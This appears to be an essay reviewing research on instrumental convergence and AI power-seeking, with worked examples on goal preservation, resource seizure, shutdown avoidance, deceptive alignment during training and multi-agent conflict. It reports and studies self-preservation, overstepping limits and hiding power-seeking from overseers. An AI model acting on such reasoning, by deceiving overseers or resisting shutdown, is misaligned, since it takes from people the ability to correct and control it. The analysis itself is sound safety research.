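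The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about getting *a* or *b*, changing its desires never helps, and it hurts if the agent now prefers *b*. If it also cares whether its desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

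The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent knows them all in advance, it has ten plans, and only one involves taking the first prize, so it waits on the first day with 90% probability.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list: self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent that improves its own thinking may leave more to chance, because it cannot foresee what it will later decide. A very disruptive agent may also leave more to chance by staying alive.

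A bias towards more choices is also not always a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If it can play up to ten times, it has eleven plans, ten of which begin with roulette. An agent equally likely to adopt any of them will probably play at least once. But this result depends on the safe option ending the game. An agent that stays safe normally has many more choices to make, and if we add those to the model, most plans may begin with the safe option instead.

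### Similar outcomes usually have similar scores

Gallow's result about pairs of plans is compatible with a strong tendency towards one first step. Suppose an agent can deliver goods to either of two towns without a truck, or to any of ten towns if it gets one. For any two of its twelve plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. If each plan is also equally likely to be the best of the twelve, the agent will get a truck ten times out of twelve. Arbital's test for a convergent strategy is likewise based on how often the best plan falls in a class, rather than on comparing plans in pairs. Gallow's third bias partly captures the tendency to get a truck, since a truck allows more choices later.

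It is harder to accept the assumption that knowing how much an agent values one outcome tells us nothing about how much it values another. Paperclip makers and diamond makers may care a little about how they get a result, but they care mostly about the result itself. So an agent that likes 1,000 paperclips made with its own electricity will probably also like 1,000 made with somebody else's.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent can flip a coin to get *x* or *y*, or first build a machine that lets it choose. The four possible outcomes are *x* and *y*, each with or without the machine. Suppose the scores of all four follow the same normal distribution, and the scores for *x* are unrelated to those for *y*. The correlation in the table is between the score for *x* with the machine and the score for *x* without it, and likewise for *y*.

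| Correlation | Probability that the agent builds the machine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 87% |
| 0.99 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% |

The top row uses Gallow's assumptions, which already favour building the machine because it gives the agent a choice and leaves less to chance. In the bottom row, the agent cares only about the result, as in Tarsney's model, and always builds the machine. Gallow and Tarsney therefore disagree more about how similar the outcomes seem to the agent than about rationality. The lower rows seem more realistic for most of what people would call goals. But similarity between outcomes could also be a reason not to build the machine, if the agent disliked every outcome that involved having built it.

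Gallow also warns that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Similarly, an agent might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to dancing the Macarena, yet be unlikely to do either. This is true of single acts, but power-seeking is a large class of acts, and the class can be probable even if each act in it is not. Tarsney adds that the exact probability matters less here than one might think, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

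### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change, so his theorems do not address whether an agent would protect its goal. Gallow thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

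Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for universal strategies relies only on means-rationality. According to them, abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of means-rationality. Suppose a paperclip maker stops caring about paperclips at noon and starts caring about stamps. It makes no paperclips in the afternoon, but it no longer has the goal of making them, so it isn't neglecting the means to any of its goals.

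The argument is most convincing if the goal simply lapses. It is less clear what to think if the agent deliberately causes the change. At 11:59, the paperclip maker might press a button that will make it care about stamps from noon. It still wants paperclips when it presses the button, and it can foresee that there will be fewer of them as a result. Pressing the button looks like an ordinary mistake about means, like selling its factory for no reason. Gallow's agent faces this kind of decision because it evaluates a change of desires by its current desires.

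A commenter on the LessWrong post of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought the dispute was mostly about words. The commenter worried about systems that care about something incompatible with human values in the way that Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would call whatever a system cares about in that way its terminal, or final, goal. The commenter may be right about such systems, but if Southan and colleagues are right, we can't infer from a system's skill in choosing means that it cares about its goals in that way. A system could then pursue its present goal very effectively without having any reason to resist a change to it.

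### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument also assumes that gathering resources promotes nearly any goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this assumption stops seeming obvious once one asks what "promote" means.

The natural definition, that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, needs a baseline for comparison, and two candidates fail. The first is the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the act. In one of Sharadin's examples, Artie will get a job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but doesn't make it more likely, because he would have got it anyway. The second is the chance of success before the act. In another example, Artie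 has a 95% chance of a permanent post if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes occasionally and almost none if he never publishes. Because he will probably publish regularly, his chance beforehand is about 91%. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75%, yet it would be odd to say that this works against his goal.

Sharadin's solution is to compare an act with a particular alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal rather than never publishing, but not rather than publishing regularly. The claim about resources then splits into two:

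- Acquiring extreme amounts of resources, rather than none, promotes nearly any goal.
- Acquiring extreme amounts, rather than moderate amounts, promotes nearly any goal.

Sharadin accepts the first claim but thinks it is harmless, because agents will rarely have to choose between everything and nothing. Designers could make sure of this by giving every system a moderate income. He thinks the second claim is false, though it would be alarming if it were true. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

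He reaches a similar conclusion about another account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. If an agent's goal is to count every grain of sand, each grain it counts brings the world closer to that goal. Owning more land or computers does not by itself bring the world closer to what a goal describes, unless the goal is about owning them.

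The comparison with a particular alternative fits decision theory well, and Tarsney's definitions already compare two positions. The gum example is less decisive, because a rich buyer might find some way to make the purchase very slightly more certain, just as Bostrom's agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could always use a little more equipment to check its count. Suppose a million dollars raised the chance of getting the gum from 99.9% to 99.91%. On Sharadin's account the money would promote the goal, but the buyer would accept only about a 0.01% risk of losing the gum to get it. Almost any drawback to acquiring the money would outweigh the benefit. An agent with a modest goal may therefore have a reason to gather more resources, but one too weak to affect what it does.

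Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, are harder for Sharadin's argument to handle. He points out that nobody has shown most possible goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. An attempt to gain extreme amounts can also fail in ways that a modest attempt cannot.

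The probability of achieving a goal is a poor measure here, though, because an agent that wants as many digits as possible never finishes. The expected number of digits is a better measure. Suppose a modest plan would certainly produce a trillion digits, while trying to seize much larger resources would produce ten trillion if it succeeded and none if it failed. An agent that values every digit equally would choose the modest plan if the seizure had a 5% chance of success, but would attempt the seizure if the chance were 20%.

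## From a useful strategy to one an agent pursues

The agent that weighed a modest plan against seizing resources cared only about the digits of π. If it had also cared about the people who owned the resources, it might not have taken them even if success was certain. So knowing that power would be useful to an agent isn't enough to predict whether the agent will seek it, or how far it would go.

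### Three claims of increasing strength

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments from instrumental convergence often run together. Applied to power, they are:

- Usefulness: power would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

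Bostrom inferred from a strategy's usefulness that agents would pursue it. According to Thorstad, many later authors define instrumental convergence only as the claim that certain strategies are useful, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue them.

Thorstad offers himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money in a smaller way, since he hopes his employer will pay him every month. Likewise, few people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. He thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

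An agent may not pursue a strategy that is useful for one of its goals, because it may have other goals too. Thorstad (2026) makes this point about survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. It is even harder to show that an agent would pursue a strategy to the point of catastrophe, because a catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals, such as running the best restaurant in Paris, which requires diners.

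One reply is that scruples keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and a misaligned AI system might not have any. The paperclip maker has none, since it cares only about paperclips. But the reply also assumes that the misaligned system cares too little about people to be deterred by their losses. Thorstad thinks that anyone who relies on this assumption has to defend it, and that the difficulty of building a perfectly obedient system is a poor defence. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him, to show that a disobedient system need not be willing to do serious harm.

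A system might also have scruples that are slightly wrong. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) imagine one that has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even a little from ours and it considers enough ways to make money, it will probably find some that it classes as honest but we would call fraud. The more schemes it can think of, the more of these it is likely to find. A system with scruples could therefore still do serious harm, though this example assumes that its desire for money has no limit.

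### What an agent weighs

Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on power-seeking AI, came to think he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. In his essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he asks what would have to be true for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that people did not intend.

Some of the conditions concern the kind of agent the system is. It must be able to make plans and choose between them, it must act on those plans, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. At least one of the plans it considers must involve going rogue. It must also care about results far enough in the future that it would have time to gain power and use it. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because running a company or carrying out a scientific project takes similar abilities.

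He is less sure that going rogue would make sense to such a system. That depends on how its best rogue plan compares with its best alternative, and the comparison involves several things:

- how satisfied the agent would be without going rogue;
- how much it wants the power it would gain;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain it;
- how likely it is to succeed;
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

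Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has about an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she would have to abandon her life and live abroad under a false name, so the money would be worth less to her than the same sum won in a lottery. She would have to lie and steal, which she may dislike for its own sake. If the police caught her, she would be much worse off than if she had never tried. She would also have to leave her job, which is a greater loss if she likes it.

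If an agent can put numbers on all of these, a simple version of the comparison is that it will seek power when

*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × *F* − *C* > *S*.

Here *p* is its chance of success, *G* is the value it places on the power it would gain, and *F* is the value it places on failing. *C* is how much it dislikes the steps it would have to take, and *S* is the value of its best alternative. The formula shows how these considerations combine, though Carlsmith does not assume that AI systems calculate expected values this strictly.

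Suppose a paperclip maker runs a factory for a company. It values carrying on as it is at 70 and controlling the country's steel supply at 100. To get control, it would have to deceive its owners, which it dislikes by 10. If it failed, they would switch it off, which it values at 0. With a 50% chance of success, trying is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40,

which is well below 70. The agent would need a chance of more than 80% to make the attempt worthwhile. The table shows what happens at 90% and how a single further change can alter the result.

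| Situation | Value of trying | Value of not trying | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success | 40 | 70 | No |
| 90% chance of success | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| 90%, and its present work is worth 85 | 80 | 85 | No |
| 90%, and it dislikes the deception by 30 | 60 | 70 | No |
| 90%, and it values failure at −150 | 65 | 70 | No |
| 90%, and it must share the steel, which lowers the prize to 85 | 66.5 | 70 | No |

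In every row, the agent would take control of the steel supply if it could do so without giving anything up or taking any risk. Power is therefore useful to the agent in all of them, but it seeks power in only one.

Designers can try to change any of these numbers. Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping what a system wants and shaping the options it has, and he thinks alignment researchers have focused too much on perfecting one or the other. Societies reduce crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Neither method would work well enough alone, partly because few people could be trusted with unlimited power.

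The comparison is much simpler if an AI system can take over the world easily and in many different ways, as much of the older literature assumes. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so it hardly needs to consider failure. It can also choose a route that involves little it dislikes, so *C* is close to 0. The condition becomes *G* > *S*, which even a slight preference for having power satisfies. In these circumstances, showing that power is useful to the system comes close to showing that the system will pursue it, which helps explain why earlier authors did not always separate the two.

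Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would be in this position if AI abilities increased very fast. He also doubts that having many routes would let a system get around every scruple. If designers could reliably make it unwilling to lie, manipulate people, hack computers or do anything that the people around it would object to, they might block most of the routes at once. Ngo and colleagues' example of slightly mistaken honesty is a reason to doubt that designers could do this reliably, although an action that one prohibition misses may still be covered by another.

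The size of an incentive matters even if its direction is certain. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent with a goal that takes time to achieve has an incentive to make people less likely to override it. The argument assumes no distribution over goals, but it applies only if the goal does not itself require people to flourish and the agent expects overrides only to interfere, never to correct its mistakes. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

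### Goals that weaken the incentive

An agent with a short-term goal may have no time to benefit from power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system has to finish a piece of code within ten minutes. Extra computers might help, but the system might not be able to break into them in time. Ngo and colleagues point out that a robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee has reason to survive only until it has fetched it. How short-term a goal must be to remove the incentive to seek power depends on how quickly the agent could gain power and use it, and ten minutes might be enough for a program that can copy itself in seconds.

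Many useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future. But people will also want help growing a company over five years or saving for retirement. A system could also acquire a long-term goal by accident. For example, one trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals without a time limit may be easier for a network to learn, because "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

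A bounded goal is one that the agent can achieve completely, or almost completely, with limited resources. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has such a goal, but it can always become a little more certain of its count. Suppose it is 99.99% sure that it has succeeded, and would be 99.999% sure if it took over the laboratories that make the best measuring instruments. If people would destroy its paperclips after a failed takeover, it should try only if its chance of success is greater than

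0.9999 / 0.99999 ≈ 99.991%.

A 1 in 10,000 risk of failure would be enough to deter it. But if people would simply switch the agent off and leave the paperclips in their box, it would lose nothing by failing, so even a 1% chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. A bounded goal therefore protects people well only if the agent risks losing what it already has.

Designers could also give the agent a slight dislike of effort. If the agent counted the effort of a takeover as a loss of 0.001, a gain in certainty of 0.00009 would not make up for it. But the agent might copy its own program without the dislike of effort and leave the copy to do the work. If making the copy took hardly any effort, the dislike would give little protection unless the agent also objected to creating ambitious successors.

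An agent that dislikes being in control has a reason to refuse power whichever route is open, whereas one that dislikes only a step along the way, such as lying, may still take over if it finds an honest way to do so. In the steel example, suppose an aversion to control lowers the value of control from 100 to 60. Carrying on as before is worth 70, so the agent won't try to take over even if success is certain and it can avoid deceiving anyone.

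Carlsmith mentions such an aversion as one way to shape a system's motives, but he notes that a system can't be averse to every kind of power and still be useful. One that runs a company has to spend money, sign contracts and direct other people's work. Its designers would have to make it averse only to power that nobody meant it to have, so it would need to understand their intentions fairly well. It would also need to be averse to another agent gaining that power on its behalf, or it could achieve much the same result by building a partner without the aversion.

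Some researchers have tried to remove only the incentive to stay on. Thorstad examines a method by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter running times, while still doing as well as they can in whatever time they have. In his example, an agent on a small grid collects coins and can press a button to get more time. An ordinary agent learns to press it because more time means more coins. An agent trained with this method presses it only about half the time, however many coins it would gain.

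Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax. An agent can often do more good if it lasts longer, so a system that doesn't care about staying on will sometimes stop when its work is most needed. He thinks whether designers should accept the loss depends on how strongly their systems would otherwise resist shutdown, which is one reason he wants better evidence for the three claims.

### Goals compatible with training

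Developers reward some behaviour during training and discourage the rest, so a system is unlikely to end up with a goal that would have made it fail throughout. If most of the remaining goals gave it no reason to seek power, a proof about all possible goals would be of little interest.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) investigated whether the incentive to avoid shutdown survives this selection. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the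 end.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent that can either shut down or continue in a situation it never encountered in training. It assumes that all the states the agent could reach from there are also new. Training then places no constraint on the rewards of these states, so swapping the rewards of any two of them turns one goal compatible with training into another.

Suppose one compatible goal gives a reward of 8 for shutting down, which the agent collects once. It also gives 0.5 for each step in a room where the agent can stay for ever. If *γ* = 0.9, staying there is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent prefers to shut down. If we exchange the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.5 and the room is worth 80, so the agent prefers to continue. With *n* such rooms, there are *n* different exchanges that turn a goal favouring shutdown into one that does not. An agent equally likely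 to learn any compatible goal would therefore avoid shutdown with a probability of at least

*n* / (*n* + 1),

which is 90% if there are nine rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar list this equal likelihood among their simplifying assumptions. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it gives enough weight to later rewards, and that it can't return to any state it knows from training. They would like future work to relax these assumptions and test how likely they are to hold.

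Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, as he rejected counting the ways to harm an old lady. He adds that learning carries over to new situations. Someone who finds an unattended pet albino snake will probably not steal it, even if they have never faced that choice, because they have learned elsewhere that stealing is wrong. Networks also learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes will probably lean against stealing an albino snake too.

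CoinRun supports Thorstad on this point. If the agent had learned a random set of rewards for every arrangement it had not yet seen, it would probably have wandered about when the coin moved. Instead it ran to the end of the level, so it had learned something simple and general but wrong. The game also supports Krakovna and Kramar, because it shows that success in training does not reveal which of several compatible goals an agent has learned. Their theorem can't be used to estimate how likely a trained system is to avoid shutdown, but it shows that an agent can behave well in familiar situations and still have goals that would favour avoiding shutdown in new ones.

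### How training can reward gaining power

Ngo and colleagues' main rule of thumb for forecasting which compatible goal a system will learn is that, other things being equal, it is more likely to be one that correlates more consistently with reward. They assume that developers first train a network to predict large amounts of data and then reward it for behaviour that people approve of.

Universal strategies have an advantage under this rule. Many real tasks require resources, so training may repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until the system values them for their own sake. Suppose developers train a system on 1,000 business tasks, and getting a larger budget helps it earn reward in 900 of them, while baking good bread helps in only three. A desire for larger budgets would fit the rewards on far more tasks than a desire for good bread. Ngo and colleagues compare this to how people evolved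 to want social approval, which was correlated with reproductive success among their ancestors.

Power would then be a final goal as well as a useful means. Carlsmith thinks this is a real possibility but points out that it needs a different argument. The usual argument for instrumental convergence is meant to apply to nearly any goal, while this one depends on a specific hypothesis about what training produces.

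A competing hypothesis is that the system will learn to follow instructions. If doing so earns reward in all 1,000 tasks, then by the same rule, the system should learn it even more readily than it learns to want a large budget. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental connections between rewards and other things, but they expect some to remain. They also expect supervisors to make consistent mistakes. For example, if supervisors often reward answers that are convincing but false, being convincing will earn more reward than being truthful.

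According to Ngo and colleagues, gaining power often leads to useful results, which earn reward. A system that gathers extra money or access, for example, may do its job better. If developers penalise the power-seeking they notice, training might therefore discourage those attempts while still rewarding discreet ones.

A system with a mistaken long-term goal could also have reason to behave well during training. Earning high reward makes people more likely to trust it and to use copies of it later. It also makes training less likely to change the goal, because training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behaviour. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires a system that already has a long-term goal and knows enough about its own training to plan around it. A system with a mistaken short-term goal has no reason to wait, so it will tend to act on the goal at once, which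 gives training a chance to correct it. If Ngo and colleagues are right, training removes mistaken short-term goals more easily than mistaken long-term goals, which are the ones that make power most useful.

### Understanding what people want

Thorstad thinks these worries underestimate how well language models understand human aims. The agent that collected keys and ignored chests had learned from a very simple game, while a language model learns from text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards opening chests. He cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that models with this kind of understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal.

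Ngo and colleagues had already replied to this kind of argument. They write that a model may fully understand what its developers wanted, but it "does not select goals by itself". A training algorithm selects them, favouring goals that earn high reward and are simple to represent, whether or not anyone would want them. Better understanding can even make things worse if the rewards are wrong, because a system that understands its supervisors well can better predict which false answers they will believe.

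Understanding still makes some errors less likely. A network can't learn to care about people's wishes unless it can represent them, and language models have learned a great deal about those wishes before developers start rewarding their behaviour. Ngo and colleagues mention that InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. They use the example to show that a system can carry a goal into unfamiliar situations, but in this case the goal was close to the one its developers intended. Broad understanding should therefore help most with mistakes like collecting useless keys, where training failed to make the intended goal clear, and much less where supervisors consistently reward the wrong thing.

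Even a system that cares imperfectly about people might stop when they ask it to. Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to shut down would change what many agents expect, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. Suppose a system values shutting down at 0, continuing safely at 10 and causing a disaster at −100. If it thinks the risk of disaster is 1%, continuing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If an urgent warning raises its estimate to 20%, continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so it will shut down. The same warning would not persuade a system that cared only about paperclips, because that system would learn from it that someone was about to interrupt its work and that it had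 less time to prevent this.

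## When several agents want the same resources

A paperclip maker can come into conflict with people because both need energy. If it needed nothing they had, it could ignore their requests and still live peacefully beside them. Two AI agents can come into conflict for the same reason. Suppose the paperclip maker and the diamond maker share a valley whose rivers and winds can supply 1,000 megawatts. Neither objects to the other's product, but energy used to bend wire can't also be used to compress carbon. They don't compete for the wire-bending machines, because the diamond maker doesn't want them.

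Universal strategies therefore tend to bring agents with unrelated goals into conflict, while goal-specific ones usually don't. Some universal strategies cause more rivalry than others. If the paperclip maker invents a better cable, the diamond maker can copy the design, but they can't both use the same copper. Energy, matter and land are rivalrous, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for everyone else.

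The conflict may take time to appear. Suppose two agents each start with 10 megawatts and double their use every year. After five years they will be using 640 megawatts in total, and they will have no reason for conflict if the supply can cover that. A year later they would need 1,280 megawatts, which may be more than the supply. Turner made the same point when he proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture.

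Agents with similar goals may also compete. Two agents that want as many paperclips as possible to exist can pool their resources, but if each wants to own as many as possible, they will compete for the wire-bending machines as well as the electricity.

### Two cases without rivalry

Under the definitions of power that Tarsney uses, one agent can gain power without another losing any. In his example, some friends who all like mushrooms and green peppers are ordering a pizza together. They are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend can therefore get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order.

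The example leaves out the possibility that people may refuse to give way. If the friends wanted different toppings and insisted on them, one of them could be sure of getting anchovies only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney thinks that power must then be at least partly rivalrous, and that an agent seeking power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves the question of exactly when this happens to later work.

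Turner imagined a universe split into two halves, with people in one and an AI system in the other. People choose the system's utility function at the start, and after that nothing in either half can affect the other. Each side's total utility is the sum of what it gets from the two halves. The system might still fill its half with paperclips, and its designers would still struggle to specify a goal that led to something better. But it would have no reason to seek power over people, because they could not help or hinder it. This holds if the system considers only what its actions cause. Turner set aside other decision theories, under which it might commit in advance to some kind of threat.

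In the divided universe, agents have no contact with each other and share no resources. On a shared planet, people own power stations the system could use, and they can reach the switch that turns it off. Turner concluded that the danger from power-seeking depends on an agent's environment as well as its goals.

### Power when one side's gain is the other's loss

The POWER measure described earlier averages how well an agent could do across its possible goals. With several agents, how well one can do depends on how the others behave. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner dealt with this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, posted as midco and TurnTrout (2021). They take every player's strategy as given and ask how well one player could do by responding to the others as effectively as possible:

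power of player *i* = E[max over *a* of the expected reward from *a*, given the others' strategies]

Here *a* is an action open to player *i*, and E is the average over the goals that player might have.

A small game shows how the measure works. Every night the diamond maker hides 10 units of fuel in either an east shed or a west shed, and the paperclip maker searches one shed. The paperclip maker takes all the fuel if it finds it, and otherwise the diamond maker keeps it. Each agent's reward is the amount of fuel it ends up with, so the two rewards always add up to 10. A game whose rewards have a fixed total is called a constant-sum game.

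| How they play | Paperclip maker's power | Diamond maker's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond maker always hides west, paperclip maker always searches east | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Diamond maker tosses a coin, paperclip maker always searches east | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Both toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the top row, the paperclip maker finds nothing, but it could take everything by switching sheds, so its power is 10. The diamond maker's power is also 10, since it can keep everything as long as the paperclip maker keeps searching the east shed. They can't both end up with the fuel. The friends with the pizza have absolute power in the same way, because each friend's power is calculated assuming the others will keep behaving as they do.

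Stavrianos proved that in any constant-sum game the players' powers add up to at least the fixed total. They equal that total if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Turner had expected the sum to be constant however the players behaved, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. The sum can exceed the total because a mistake counts twice. The player who makes it could have done better by avoiding it, and an opponent could have done better by exploiting it. In chess, two perfect players can't both have the power to win, but two beginners can, because perfect play would easily beat either of them.

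As players improve, they leave one another fewer openings, and one player's power increasingly comes at another's expense. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity. He thinks it fits the idea that agents will not fight over resources until they are fairly advanced.

The theorem assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed, and it doesn't show that this is true of agents with unrelated goals. The paperclip maker's and the diamond maker's interests are completely opposed if all that matters is how they divide a fixed stock of fuel, but not if they could both gain by building another power station together, or both lose by burning down the sheds in a fight.

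At the other extreme, all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that each player would then have as much power as if everyone else were following its orders. This seems to require coordination as well as shared goals. Suppose two workers can lift a beam only together, and the job is worth 10 to each of them at the north site but 4 at the south site. If each is committed to going south, neither can get more than 4 by changing plans alone. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports only a partial result for shared rewards. It hypothesizes that power becomes scarcer as goals become less aligned.

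### Unrelated goals on a grid

Most pairs of goals are neither identical nor opposed. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulated two agents with unrelated goals moving around a grid. One represented a human and the other a powerful AI system. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random reward functions while the AI agent moved at random. The human agent then stopped learning, and the AI agent learned the best response to it. Harris chose this order to represent AI systems that learn much faster than people.

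When the two agents had identical goals on a grid of nine squares, the human agent had more POWER with the AI agent in the centre, where the AI agent had the most moves available, than with the AI agent in a corner. The human agent even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI agent was in the centre than when their positions were swapped. With independent goals, the human agent had the least POWER when the AI agent was in the centre. Across all 81 arrangements of the two agents, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Harris calls this instrumental misalignment by default. The correlation between their POWER rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

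In a larger maze, Harris compared agents that could pass through each other with agents that could not occupy the same square. The ban on sharing squares made short-sighted agents less opposed, because both preferred to keep their distance, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI agent had its highest POWER in positions where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris made the agents more far-sighted.

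These results are weaker evidence about unrelated goals than they seem, because each reward in the simulations depends on where both agents are. When the AI agent moves, the rewards on every square around the human agent change. A paperclip maker's rewards wouldn't depend on where the diamond maker is standing. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own square, and the agents could pass through each other, neither one's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlation would have been zero, as in Turner's divided universe. So the conflict on the small grid comes from how Harris defined the goals. The corridor is better evidence, since an agent trapped in a dead end loses options whatever its goal. Harris describes the findings as anecdotal examples and hopes others will study the question systematically.

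### Whether people can use the same strategies

If AI systems gain influence through strategies that serve nearly any goal, those strategies should serve people's goals too. Paul Christiano examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can later use it for many different ends.

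The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" the strategy by copying it, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Suppose people hold 90 units of influence and an AI system holds 10. The people can be divided into nine groups with 10 units each. If every group can do whatever the system does, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much as the system, and people as a whole should expect to keep 90%. This is only an expectation, because if a single winner takes everything, people have a 90% chance of getting it all and a 10% chance of getting nothing.

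The distinction between universal and goal-specific strategies explains why copying might work. Christiano's assumption requires that a good plan for a particular long-term goal can be turned into a plan for gaining flexible influence. A plan to make paperclips can usually be turned into one because most of its steps are universal, and people who wanted influence would not need the rest.

Christiano also considered how the assumption could fail, most obviously if alignment is difficult. To keep up with an AI system, people would need AI systems that gathered influence on their behalf. If developers know how to build a system that is good at gaining resources but not one that hands those resources over to people, then people can't copy the AI's strategy, however well they understand it. A partial solution to alignment could still leave some people behind. For example, it may be easier to train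 a system to earn money, which is simple to measure, than to improve a country's laws. People who mainly wanted money would then have an advantage over people who wanted better laws.

Some values also give their holders an advantage in the competition. Christiano argued that if people care less about the long term than other actors do, and so spend less of their resources on influencing it, unaligned AI systems may gain a one-time advantage without any change in how the competition works afterwards. If people devote 45 of their 90 units to the long-term future while the AI system devotes all 10 of its own, the system starts with 10 / 55, or about 18%, of the influence over that future. If both sides' resources then grow at the same rate, its share stays at 18%.

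The researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value to them, especially if more thought would have made them care more about the long term. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the future. He was particularly concerned that they might give resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which would do more damage than if they only stopped competing. If the owners of 30 units stop competing, the AI system's share of the remaining resources rises from 10% to 10 / 70, or about 14%. If they give it the 30 units, its share rises to 40%.

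Other differences in values matter year after year. People need food, clean air and somewhere safe to live, and they want to enjoy some of what they produce. The paperclip maker can put nearly everything it earns into further growth until it starts making paperclips. If either side could grow by 10% a year by reinvesting all its gains, but people spent half of theirs, people would grow by only 5% a year.

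| Years | People's units | AI system's units | AI system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
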